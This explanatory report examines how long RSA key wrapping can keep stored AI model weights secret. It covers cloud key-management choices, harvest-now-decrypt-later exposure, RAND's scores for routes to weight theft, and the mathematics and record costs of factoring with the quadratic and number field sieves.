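# How long RSA encryption can protect stored AI model weights: the cost of factoring, recorded ciphertext and quantum computers

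## How are model weights encrypted, and which copies depend on factoring?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies that do not publish their weights use encryption to help keep them secret. They encrypt the weights with a fast cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), and some organisations then encrypt the cipher's key with RSA. RSA is safe only while large numbers are hard to factor into primes. Someone who copies the encrypted weights and the RSA-encrypted key today may therefore be able to read the weights years from now, if factoring gets much easier or somebody builds a large enough quantum computer.

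Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the expense of building the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens for someone who already has the weights (a token is a word or a piece of one).

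Suppose a company has trained a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights fill a 2-terabyte file. The company encrypts the file with AES-256, using a random 256-bit (32-byte) key. It then encrypts that key with an RSA-2048 public key, a step called key wrapping, and stores the 256-byte result next to the file. To load the model, an authorised machine uses the RSA private key to recover the AES key, then uses that key to decrypt the weights.

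Now suppose somebody copies both the file and the wrapped key. Guessing the AES key is hopeless, since there are about 10^77 possibilities. But the RSA public key contains a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. They can then unwrap the 32-byte AES key and decrypt all 2 terabytes. Neither the size of the file nor the strength of AES makes this harder. If the company wrapped the keys to its earlier checkpoints (versions it saved partway through training) under the same RSA key, the attacker can decrypt those too without factoring another number.

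### Symmetric keys, public keys and RSA

AES-256 is a form of symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. It is fast enough for terabytes, but it is hard to get the key to everybody who needs it and nobody else. Public-key encryption addresses this problem with a pair of keys. The owner publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other private to decrypt it. Public-key encryption is slow, though, and RSA can encrypt only short messages. A 2,048-bit RSA key with a common form of padding can encrypt at most 190 bytes, which is enough for an AES key but far too little for a weights file. People who encrypt with RSA therefore nearly always use it to wrap (encrypt) other keys.

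A toy RSA key can be built from the primes 3 and 11. The public key contains their product, 33, and an exponent, here 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. To decrypt the result, the key's owner uses the private exponent, 7, and computes the remainder of 31⁷ on division by 33. Because 31 = 33 − 2, this is the same as the remainder of (−2)⁷ = −128, and adding 4 × 33 = 132 gives the original number, 4.

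The owner found the 7 by computing (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looking for a number that, multiplied by the public exponent 3, leaves remainder 1 on division by 20. Seven does, since 3 × 7 = 21. For any two distinct primes p and q and public exponent e, the private exponent d has to satisfy

e × d ≡ 1 (mod (p − 1)(q − 1)),

and Fermat's little theorem, applied to each prime, then guarantees that raising a message to the power e and the result to the power d gives the message again, modulo pq. An outsider sees only 33 and 3. Getting from there to 7 takes the number 20, and getting 20 takes the primes. With 33 anybody can do it in their head. Nobody has proved that reading an RSA message requires factoring, but factoring is certainly enough.

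Real systems mix the key with random bytes before encrypting it, using a padding scheme that today is usually OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding). Padding matters because some attacks on RSA don't involve factoring. Bleichenbacher attacks exploit the way a server responds to malformed padding, and RAND cites them as an example of a flaw that keeps returning in small variations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that in October 2023 it stopped accepting key wrapping with the older padding that these attacks exploit.

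Two machines that are both online can agree on a key without wrapping it. In a key exchange, each machine picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends only the public value. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both get the same result, which becomes their session key. An eavesdropper who sees both public values cannot feasibly compute the secrets or the key. For years, most key exchange has used elliptic curves, which rely on a different hard problem from factoring.

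In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an attacker records encrypted data today to read it once somebody can break the encryption. For weights under RSA, the attacker must record the wrapped key as well as the encrypted file, because factoring helps only by letting them unwrap that key. A copy is therefore at risk from factoring only if RSA wraps its key and an outsider can obtain both the file and the wrapped key. The common kinds of copy differ considerably in whether they meet these two conditions.

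### Files at rest in cloud storage

A large file in a commercial cloud is normally protected by several layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, a wrapping key encrypts the data key, and the provider's key service protects the wrapping key, often inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. If the wrapping key is an RSA key, the file's secrecy depends on factoring being hard. The large providers have made different choices about which type of wrapping key to use.

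When customers manage their own keys on Microsoft's Azure, Azure Storage uses the customer's key to wrap the account's root data key. According to Microsoft, the supported keys are RSA keys of 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 bits, so these customers rely on factoring being hard. A weights file in an account with a 2,048-bit customer key is very close to the opening example. Azure's ordinary Key Vault doesn't offer AES keys. A separate product, Managed HSM, does, but switching to it may not avoid RSA for storage, because Microsoft lists the same three RSA key sizes in its instructions for connecting Managed HSM to Azure Storage. The RSA requirement does not apply to customers who let Microsoft manage their keys.

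Changing the key does little to protect copies already taken. Microsoft describes replacing the wrapping key at least every two years as typical good practice. This re-encrypts the root key but not the stored data, so someone who copied the wrapped root key before the change could still recover it by factoring the old RSA number, and it would still unlock the data. Revocation has a similar limit, because disabling the key stops Azure from reading the files but doesn't stop an attacker from working on a copy held elsewhere.

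AWS mostly keeps RSA out of the chain of keys. Its Key Management Service (KMS) can hold a symmetric key at the top, and RSA is used when a customer generates that key elsewhere and imports it. According to AWS's *Protecting imported key material*, the customer encrypts the key, either directly or through an intermediate AES key, with the public half of an RSA pair that AWS generated inside its HSMs. In a worked example on its security blog, AWS uses RSA-4096 to import a 32-byte key into a symmetric KMS key. Customers can also keep RSA keys in KMS for encryption or signing, and could wrap the key to a weights file with one of them. A file contains nothing that factoring could break if all the keys above it are symmetric and AWS generated the top one itself.

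An attacker has few chances to get an imported key. The RSA-wrapped copy crosses the network once, inside a connection with its own encryption, so the attacker would have to record and decrypt that connection or find a copy the customer left on a disk. Factoring the RSA import key would then let the attacker unwrap the key at the top of the customer's chain. To decrypt the weights, the attacker would also need the encrypted files and the wrapped data keys.

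Google Cloud encrypts all the data it stores with AES-256, under keys that Google owns and manages, and customers can add another layer with their own keys. According to Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, Google recommends a hybrid method for importing keys, in which a 3,072-bit RSA key wraps a one-time AES key and the AES key wraps the customer's key. Oracle's *Importing Symmetric Keys* also has customers wrap AES keys with RSA-OAEP before importing them. Google's stored files look more like AWS's than Azure's, because RSA protects keys during import and AES encrypts the data. The evidence is weaker than for AWS and Azure, though, since the account of importing comes from a vendor.

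Encryption at rest guards against people who carry off disks or raw storage. When an authorised user reads a file on Azure, the storage service has the key vault unwrap the key, and the user receives readable data. A thief with that user's login receives the same readable data and does not need to factor anything. A thief without a login would have to take the raw storage and the wrapped root key from inside Microsoft's own systems. So although Azure's encryption depends in principle on factoring being hard, very few attackers are in a position to exploit that.

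### Backups and exported files

Copies that leave the storage service are more exposed. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes an application that sends a design to a manufacturing partner every Friday, where the design must stay confidential for ten years. Each export is a single envelope containing the design, encrypted with a fresh AES-256 key, and that key, encrypted with the partner's public key using RSA-OAEP. Eisele points out that anyone who saves the envelope today and obtains the private key years later can open it. Using a fresh AES key each week does not prevent this, because the partner's RSA key stays the same and one factorisation would let an attacker open every export they had saved.

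A company may well produce this kind of envelope when it encrypts a backup of its weights to a public key, or ships weights to a customer who runs the model on their own machines. The ciphertext and the wrapped key are then stored or sent together, so anyone who obtains one also obtains the other. A backup encrypted under a symmetric key that never leaves the company's key service does not have this problem.

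Organisations also lose track of backups. RAND notes that weights can end up outside the main defences in leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies. Similar losses have happened in other fields. Attackers found backups of Uber's user data in a less secure environment, and someone stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million people. A thief can use an unencrypted copy of the weights immediately, but if RSA protects the copy's encryption key, how long the weights stay secret depends on how long factoring takes.

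### Traffic between machines

When a company moves weights between data centres, an eavesdropper would most likely record a session encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most internet connections, or with a related protocol. Older versions of TLS offered a mode in which one machine encrypted the session's secret with the other's public RSA key. Anyone who recorded a server's traffic in this mode and later obtained its private key could read all the recorded sessions. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed this mode.

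Modern connections agree on their keys by elliptic-curve key exchange. Many newer ones combine it with ML-KEM, the US standard post-quantum method, because elliptic curves are also vulnerable to quantum computers. RSA is now used mainly in certificates, where a server signs with it to prove its identity. An attacker who factored a certificate's key could impersonate the server in new connections for as long as other machines accepted the certificate, but could not use the key to decrypt recordings of old connections, because it never protected their session secrets. The secrecy of most recorded network traffic therefore does not depend on factoring.

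The machines also make up new secrets for each session and discard them afterwards, which cryptographers call forward secrecy. Breaking one exchange reveals only that session, whereas breaking the RSA key in the old mode revealed years of sessions. Forward secrecy helps less with weights, because a company may send the same file many times. If it sends a 2-terabyte file to twenty data centres, an attacker could record all twenty transfers and would need to break only one, provided each session carried the whole file. If the company encrypted the file before sending it, the attacker must break that layer too, and the file's key may itself be protected with RSA.

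Using fresh secrets for each session has not always protected it. In 2015 researchers disclosed Logjam, a weakness in an older form of key exchange that uses large primes. Many servers shared the same few primes, so an attacker could do most of the computation once per prime and then break individual sessions with little extra computation. RAND notes the hypothesis that this left a significant portion of the world's TLS and other secure connections vulnerable to states.

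### Keys released to secure hardware

Model weights must be readable somewhere for the model to run. Confidential computing makes them readable only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. In a common arrangement, the hardware produces a signed statement of the code it is running, and a key service checks the statement before releasing the file's key. The service encrypts that key to a public key belonging to the hardware. If the public key is an RSA key, each release creates another RSA-wrapped copy of the 32-byte file key. Making a new RSA pair for every launch would not limit the damage much, because every release carries the same file key and an attacker needs to break only one that they recorded.

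RAND's benchmark for systems that should withstand standard operations by leading state agencies is stricter. The hardware must generate the weights' encryption key and never release it, and it may run only code that auditors have approved in advance and that returns nothing except the model's answers. Because the key never leaves the hardware, it doesn't need to be wrapped for release, and RSA plays no part in protecting it. The weights still have to reach the hardware by some other protected route. In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing on graphics processors too immature for production use, but the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step.

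### What outsiders know about AI companies' own practice

The providers' documentation doesn't show which of the available options a particular AI company uses, and company statements can be very general. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one company, evidently OpenAI since it calls Microsoft its technology partner, as saying that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through a programming interface so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". The statement gives no cipher, key length or wrapping method, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether RSA is used anywhere in protecting the weights.

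A company that says little about its encryption may still have good encryption. RAND accepts that companies have security details they cannot responsibly share, and its benchmark for defending against state attackers includes treating details of the weight security system as sensitive.

RAND's benchmarks are more definite about the cipher than about the key wrapping. The lowest of the five security levels calls for at least 128-bit encryption of the weights, in storage and on untrusted networks. The next level calls for 256-bit strength in storage, with all keys in a key management system. The US standards agency NIST rates RSA-2048 as roughly equal to a 112-bit symmetric key, so a strict reading of RAND's figures would rule out RSA-2048 wrapping even at the lowest level. A company that applied the figures only to the file's cipher could use AES-256, wrap the key with RSA-2048 and consider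 the requirement met.

### Decryption among the routes to theft

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups, and scored each for five classes of attacker after interviewing 32 experts. The classes run from an amateur with a few days and $1,000, through a criminal group of ten professionals with $1 million or an insider, to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 3 for 40 to 60 percent, and a 5 for more than 80 percent. These are RAND's scores for the routes that bear most on encryption:

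| Route | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | Leading state agency, standard operation | Top state agency, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure extra copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
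| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Side channels (leaked signals) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Even for the most capable states, defeating the encryption ranks well below tricking or bribing an employee. The row for encryption also covers forged credentials, badly generated keys and other faults around the cipher, so it overstates how feasible it is to break the cipher itself. RAND expects that only a few capable states could break the encryption's foundations. Much of the trouble with cryptographic keys that RAND documents came from somebody obtaining one. In the attack on Microsoft's Outlook that investigators call Storm-0558, intruders obtained a key, used it to forge login tokens and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. RAND's experts also warned that in well-defended systems a few people, sometimes in legal or operations departments, may hold emergency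 access to all the relevant encryption keys.

The scores are rough. They reflect what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion in 2024, the experts agreed less about states than about amateurs, and an attack counts as a success even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. The scores also assume a target with the security of an average technology company. The ranking will be different for a laboratory that has closed off the easy routes, and decryption would presumably move up, since better training and stricter logins don't protect ciphertext that somebody has already recorded. Secret progress in codebreaking is another reason for caution. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974, more than a decade before it became public, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it.

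The most relevant comparison for harvest now, decrypt later is between the wiretap and encryption rows. RAND gives a leading state agency a 60 to 80 percent chance of success at eavesdropping, and its top-priority operations more than 80 percent. Such an attacker would find it easier to record the encrypted traffic than to decrypt it.

The size of the weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. RAND assumes that terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, and suggests limiting how much data can leave some systems each year to, for example, less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. It also warns that a thief who can read the weights might take only four bits of each one, which would shrink the trillion-parameter file from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. A thief stealing ciphertext has to take the full 2 terabytes, because encrypted data do not compress.

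The key is only 32 bytes long, so it can leak through almost any channel. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak whole weights through side channels such as electrical emissions, but RAND notes that a decryption key could leak that way, and cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside a room. For as long as the owner keeps the key, an attacker who has recorded ciphertext can hope for such a leak or for a disgruntled administrator to hand the key over, and otherwise has to rely on factoring.

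With the published methods of factoring, an attacker must repeat almost all of the work for each RSA key, because every properly generated key contains its own number. Other ways of breaking encryption can be easier to reuse. RAND observes that once a state has acquired a way to undermine encryption, each further use can cost it very little, and that it could easily use the method 10,000 times a year.

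## How do the two sieves factor a number, and how fast does the cost grow?

The fastest published methods of factoring a product of two large primes, such as the one in an RSA public key, are the quadratic sieve (QS) and the number field sieve (NFS). Faster unpublished methods may exist. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which cryptography (Anthropic, 2026).

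The simplest way to factor a number N is trial division, which tests each possible divisor up to the square root of N. For a 2,048-bit key, that could take about 2^1024 divisions. Both sieves instead look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N.

### Two squares with the same remainder

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls having five minutes to factor 8051 in a school mathematics contest. He looked for a shortcut, then resorted to trial division and ran out of time. The shortcut was to write 8051 as a difference of squares, 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This method is due to Fermat, and it is fast only when the two factors are close together.

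It is slower on 1649. The first square above 1649 is 41² = 1681, and the next few squares give

41² − 1649 = 32
42² − 1649 = 115
43² − 1649 = 200.

None of these differences is a square, and Fermat's method would have to continue to 57² − 1649 = 40². In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found a way to use the failures. Although 32 and 200 are not squares, their product is 6400, which is 80². Since 41² leaves remainder 32 on division by 1649 and 43² leaves 200, the number (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 32 × 200 = 80². So 1649 divides

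(41 × 43)² − 80² = (41 × 43 − 80)(41 × 43 + 80) = 1683 × 1843.

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of 1683 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97. Euclid's method makes it easy to compute a gcd even for enormous numbers, by repeatedly replacing the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Dividing 1683 by 1649 leaves 34, dividing 1649 by 34 leaves 17, and 17 divides 34 exactly.

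The same argument works for any N that is the product of two different odd primes p and q. If a² and b² leave the same remainder when divided by N, then N divides (a − b)(a + b), so p and q must each divide one of the brackets. If they divide different brackets, the gcd of a − b and N is one of the primes. If they both divide the same bracket, the gcd is 1 or N and the attempt fails. Pomerance gives an example with N = 2041, where 601² and 1440² leave the same remainder, but 601 + 1440 = 2041, so the gcd of 1440 − 601 and N is 1.

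Failures like this don't matter much. A square that shares no factor with N has four square roots modulo N (counting only remainders on division by N). Two of them, b and −b, are useless, and the other two split N. If the method doesn't favour the useless roots, each pair of squares has an even chance of splitting N, and ten independent pairs would all fail about once in a thousand times. Almost all the computation in factoring goes into finding the pairs.

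### Smooth numbers and the matrix

For a large N, finding which of millions of differences multiply to a square requires a systematic search. Factoring the differences makes this possible, because a number is a square exactly when every prime in its factorization has an even exponent. In the 1649 example, 32 is 2⁵ and 200 is 2³ × 5², so their product is 2⁸ × 5². The unused difference, 115, is 5 × 23. It could help only if the search found another difference with a factor of 23, and finding a match for a large prime could take a long time. The sieves therefore keep only differences that are smooth, meaning that none of their prime factors exceeds a chosen bound B.

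Pomerance's worked example for 2041 uses the primes up to 7. The last four columns of this table show whether the exponent of each prime is even (0) or odd (1).

| x | x² − 2041 | Factors | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

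Each of these four columns contains two ones, so every prime has an even exponent in the product of the four differences, and the product is a square, 50,400². Modulo 2041, the product of the four x values is 311 and 50,400 is 1416. The gcd of 1416 − 311 and 2041 is 13, which gives the factorization 2041 = 13 × 157.

Finding such a set of rows, called the matrix stage, is a problem in linear algebra. A solution must exist once there are enough rows, and Pomerance (2008) gives a short proof in *Smooth numbers and the quadratic sieve*. If there are k primes up to B, each smooth number becomes a row of k zeros and ones. Any k + 1 such rows must include a set in which every column adds up to an even number, for the same reason that three vectors in a plane can't all be independent. With four primes, five smooth numbers are always enough, though in the table four were enough. By 1996, record factorisations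 used around a million primes, and solving a matrix with a million rows and columns was already a serious computation, even though nearly all its entries were zero.

### The sieving stage

The method has to find the smooth numbers before the matrix stage, and testing each difference by trial division would waste most of the effort on numbers that aren't smooth. In 1981 Pomerance adapted the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out every second number, every third number and so on. This works because multiples of a given prime also appear at regular intervals among the differences. In the 1649 example, 5 divides x² − 1649 exactly when x leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 5. It therefore divides the differences for 42 and 43, then for 47 and 48, then for 52 and 53. A program can go straight to those positions and divide out the 5s without testing the numbers in between.

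After the program has done this for every prime up to B, and for their powers, the differences it has reduced to 1 are the smooth ones. This takes an average of about ln ln B steps per difference (ln is the natural logarithm), compared with up to about B steps for trial division. For B = 1,000,000, ln ln B is about 2.6. Many computers can easily share the work, since each can search a different range.

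Smooth numbers are very rare when B is small. A larger B makes them more common, but the method then needs many more of them and the matrix grows.

The best compromise determines the running time, and a rough calculation gives its form. Suppose the differences are about as large as some number X, and write B as the u-th root of X. By a rule of thumb, about one number in u^u is smooth. About 30 percent of numbers have no prime factor above their square root, but for the tenth root the rule gives only one in ten billion. The method needs roughly B smooth numbers, so it has to examine about B × u^u candidates. At the best choice of u this comes to about

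exp(√(2 × ln X × ln ln X)),

where exp(y) means e raised to the power y. In the quadratic sieve X is a little larger than the square root of N. Substituting √N for X gives a running time of roughly exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)).

### What the number field sieve changes

The running time depends on X, so a method that tests smaller numbers will be faster. The quadratic sieve cannot make its numbers much smaller than √N, so for a 2,048-bit key they would be more than 1,024 bits long. The number field sieve tests much smaller numbers. According to Pomerance's 1996 article, their length in digits grows roughly as the two-thirds power of N's. Ignoring slower-growing factors, if N becomes eight times as long, so do the quadratic sieve's numbers, but the number field sieve's become only about four times as long.

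John Pollard proposed the idea in 1988 for numbers of a special form, and others extended it to general numbers over the next few years. It starts with a polynomial that has N as one of its values. For 1649 one could use

f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10,

since f(11) = 1331 + 242 + 66 + 10 = 1649. The coefficients are simply the digits of 1649 written in base 11.

Let α be a number for which f(α) = 0. Adding α to the ordinary fractions creates a larger system of numbers, called a number field, in which you can still add, multiply and divide. Replacing α with 11 turns any expression in α with whole-number coefficients into an ordinary whole number. This preserves sums and products modulo 1649, because f(α) is 0 and f(11) is a multiple of 1649.

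The method then looks at pairs of small whole numbers a and b. Each pair gives an ordinary number, a − 11b, and an element of the number field, a − αb. The method uses the field element's norm, which is an ordinary number, to measure its size and find its prime factors. Here the norm is a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³. For a = −1 and b = 1, the ordinary number is −12 and the norm is 5, so both are smooth even with a bound of 5. The sieving stage collects pairs for which both numbers are smooth. The matrix stage then picks a set of these pairs whose ordinary numbers multiply to a square and whose field elements also multiply to a square. Taking the two square roots, and replacing α with 11 in the second, gives two ordinary numbers whose squares leave the same remainder modulo 1649. The last step is the same gcd as before.

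This is far more work than a number as small as 1649 justifies. In the number field, even exponents also don't guarantee a square. The same problem arises with ordinary numbers if one ignores the sign. For example, −9 has only even exponents but isn't a square. A check modulo 7 can show this, because −9 leaves remainder 5 and no square does. Leonard Adleman suggested adding a set of such checks to the matrix, which makes it very likely that the final product is a square.

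*Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) divides the number field sieve into five steps: choosing the polynomials, sieving, filtering the results down to a smaller matrix, solving the matrix, and taking the square root. Sieving takes the most time, followed by solving the matrix. A record computation typically collects billions of smooth pairs before filtering.

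### How the cost grows

Mathematicians write the running times of both sieves in L-notation:

L_N[a, c] = exp((c + o(1)) × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 − a)).

The term o(1) stands for an unspecified quantity that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The number a matters most. If a were 1, the cost would be about N^c, which is exponential in the length of N. If a were 0, it would be about (ln N)^c, which is polynomial in the length, and Shor's algorithm for quantum computers is in that class. The sieves fall in between:

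- the quadratic sieve has a = 1/2 and c = 1;
- the number field sieve has a = 1/3 and c = (64/9)^(1/3), or about 1.923.

These values of a follow from the size, X, of the numbers that each method tests, because the running time contains the square root of ln X. In the quadratic sieve, ln X grows in proportion to ln N, so taking the square root gives a = 1/2. In the number field sieve, ln X grows roughly as the 2/3 power of ln N, which gives a = 1/3.

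Setting o(1) to zero gives these values:

| Length of N in bits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^65.9 | 2^63.9 |
| 896 | 2^91.2 | 2^81.9 |
| 1,024 | 2^98.5 | 2^86.8 |
| 2,048 | 2^146.4 | 2^116.9 |
| 3,072 | 2^184.3 | 2^138.7 |
| 4,096 | 2^216.8 | 2^156.5 |

Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the value of the number field sieve's running-time formula by 2^30, or about a billion. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 multiplies it by about four million. Each extra bit of key length therefore adds less protection than the one before. According to Boudot and colleagues, the required RSA key length grows roughly as the cube of the security level, where a level of s bits means an attack takes 2^s operations. For elliptic curves, the required length grows only in proportion to the level.

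### What mathematicians have proved

Anyone can check a completed factorisation by multiplying the factors together. The running times of both sieves are less certain, because they depend on the assumption that the numbers the method tests are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé (2020), in *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve*, call the number field sieve's version of this assumption "very bold, and in fact wrong in several ways", although they think it is not far wrong for very large N. They still use it because the standard analysis does. In practice the assumption has worked fairly well for both sieves.

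A similar assumption has failed for another factoring method. Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), in *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, showed that it is false for a fairly dense sequence of numbers. That method was the first conjectured to run in time L_N[1/2, 1], which is also the time conjectured for the quadratic sieve. The paper also proved that a different algorithm factors every number in that expected time. Lenstra and Pomerance had hoped to close the gap between proven and conjectured running times, but they called their victory "an empty one" because the number field sieve, whose conjectured time is faster, had already reopened the gap.

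The closest result for the number field sieve is in *Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve* (2018), where Lee and Venkatesan changed the method to choose its polynomial partly at random. They proved that this version finds two squares with the same remainder in expected time L_N[1/3, 1.923], the value long assumed for the ordinary method. They could show that the squares split N only by assuming a further conjecture, and only when N is the product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. They note that nobody has proved that the ordinary version always finishes.

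The evidence that the number field sieve works at large sizes is mostly that people have used it successfully. That is good evidence of how much computation an attacker would need with this method. It doesn't show whether a faster method exists, because all of these results describe how long particular algorithms take, and none shows that factoring has to be hard.

Don Coppersmith's variant of the number field sieve uses many polynomials and lowers c from 1.923 to 1.902. If o(1) is set to zero, this would reduce the computation at 2,048 bits by a factor of only about 2.4, and extra overhead could easily cancel that out.

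### Why only the ratios are useful

The formula doesn't specify what an operation is, so the table's figure of 2^117 for a 2,048-bit number shouldn't be read as a count of operations. An operation could be an addition, a memory access or the testing of one candidate, and these take very different amounts of time. The analysis by Le Gluher and colleagues ignores the time spent accessing memory. A program that ran a thousand times faster than another would have the same L-formula, because the o(1) term can absorb any constant factor and, as Boudot and colleagues point out, even a speedup that grows as a power of ln N.

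Published security ratings differ partly for this reason. NIST rates RSA-2048 at 112 bits, 5 bits below the table's value. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) rates it at 107 bits, which implies about a thousand times less computation than the table's value. The paper rates an 862-bit number at 74 bits, while the formula with o(1) set to zero gives about 80 bits. But Cook estimates that factoring RSA-2048 takes about 2^34 times as much computation as factoring the 862-bit number, and the formula gives about 2^36, so the two ratios differ by only a factor of about 5.

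Taking ratios removes the unknown unit of work, but it doesn't remove o(1). Le Gluher and colleagues worked out how this term behaves for the number field sieve, under the usual assumptions. Its largest part for huge N is

4 ln ln ln N / (3 ln ln N),

which shrinks extremely slowly. At 2,048 bits it is still 0.36, and including it would raise the table's value from 2^117 to 2^159. The next part is about −0.44, and including both would lower the value to 2^108. Adding more parts doesn't settle the matter, because the series seems to converge only when N has more than about 100 billion bits. For real keys, the usual choice of setting o(1) to zero amounts to keeping the first term of a series that doesn't converge.

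The ratios are more stable, but they still depend on o(1). Between 512 and 2,048 bits, the cost grows by a factor of about 2^53 if o(1) is zero or if both corrections are included, but by 2^70 with only the first correction. Le Gluher and colleagues also construct an artificial function that belongs to the same general class as these running times but has a very different o(1). Between the same two sizes, it grows by a factor of only 2^9, whereas setting o(1) to zero would suggest 2^28. Nobody thinks the number field sieve behaves like that function, but the formula alone can't rule it out. Ratios between nearby key sizes are more reliable because o(1) is likely to change less between them.

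We can compare the formula for the quadratic sieve with a recent measurement. Heinrichs and Januszewski (*cuda-mpqs*, 2026) wrote a version of the sieve that runs entirely on graphics processors. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, it factored the 100-digit challenge number RSA-100 in 51 seconds. In July 2026 they used it to factor RSA-155, which has 155 digits (512 bits), in about 701 processor-hours. The larger job took about 49,000 times as much processor time, while the formula with o(1) set to zero gives a ratio of about 33,000. An error of about 50 percent is small over such a wide range of processor time, but we can't tell from a single pair of timings how much of it comes from o(1) and how much from using 64 processors for the sieving.

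### Where the curves cross

The number field sieve has the smaller a but the larger c, so the quadratic sieve is faster for small numbers. With o(1) at zero, the two formulas are equal when

ln N / ln ln N = (64/9)² ≈ 50.6,

which happens when N has about 124 digits, or 413 bits.

In practice, the size at which the number field sieve overtakes the quadratic sieve depends on the programs and computers used. Pomerance wrote in 1996 that everyone agreed the quadratic sieve was better below 100 digits and the number field sieve above 130. That year the number field sieve factored a 130-digit challenge number in about 15 percent of the computer time that the quadratic sieve had needed for a 129-digit one. With o(1) set to zero, the formulas give almost exactly the same value for both jobs, about 2^59. The sevenfold difference comes from what the formulas leave out, and it suggests that the crossover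 was already below 124 digits.

More recent timings put the crossover near 100 digits. On a six-core desktop computer, Stamm-Wilbrandt ran msieve, which normally uses the quadratic sieve, and CADO-NFS, which uses the number field sieve. Both took about 70 seconds to factor a 79-digit number. At 110 digits, msieve took almost 14 hours and CADO-NFS took 15 minutes. These times favor CADO-NFS because it ran on twelve threads and msieve ran on one. In longer runs, CADO-NFS used 10 to 11 seconds of processor time per second of elapsed time. If it did the same at 100 digits, it needed about 80 minutes of processor time, compared with 93 minutes for msieve, so the two methods were close to equal at that size.

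The exact crossing point doesn't matter to a company choosing a key today, because a 2,048-bit key has 617 digits, far more than any of these estimates, and the gap between the methods widens quickly as keys get longer. With o(1) set to zero, the quadratic sieve takes about 4 times as much computation as the number field sieve at 512 bits, about 3,400 times as much at 1,024 bits and about 800 million times as much at 2,048 bits. Faster processors don't close this gap, because an attacker could also use them to run the number field sieve.

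## What have record factorizations cost?

The number field sieve's formula gives only the relative cost of factoring keys of different sizes, so estimating the actual cost of breaking a key requires at least one measured factorisation. Most of the measurements come from the RSA challenge numbers, which RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991 to encourage research on factoring. The company ended the challenge in 2007, but people have continued to factor the numbers. Thorsten Kleinjung's team factored RSA-768 too late to collect its $50,000 prize, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*.

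As Cook points out, the names are confusing, because some count decimal digits and others count bits. RSA-768, for example, is smaller than RSA-240.

| Number | Bits | Date | Method | Reported work | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | April 1994 | QS | about 5,000 MIPS-years | about 1,600 volunteers' machines |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | NFS | about 8,000 MIPS-years | about 300 workstations and PCs, and a Cray supercomputer |
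| RSA-768 | 768 | 12 December 2009 | NFS | just under 2,000 core-years | clusters (reference core: 2.2 GHz AMD Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | 795 | 2 December 2019 | NFS | about 1,000 core-years | clusters (reference core: 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon Gold 6130) |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 28 February 2020 | NFS | about 2,700 core-years | tens of thousands of machines (same reference core) |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | NFS | about 13.5 GPU-years | GPU clusters |
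| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | NFS | about 30 GPU-years | up to 2,048 GPUs |
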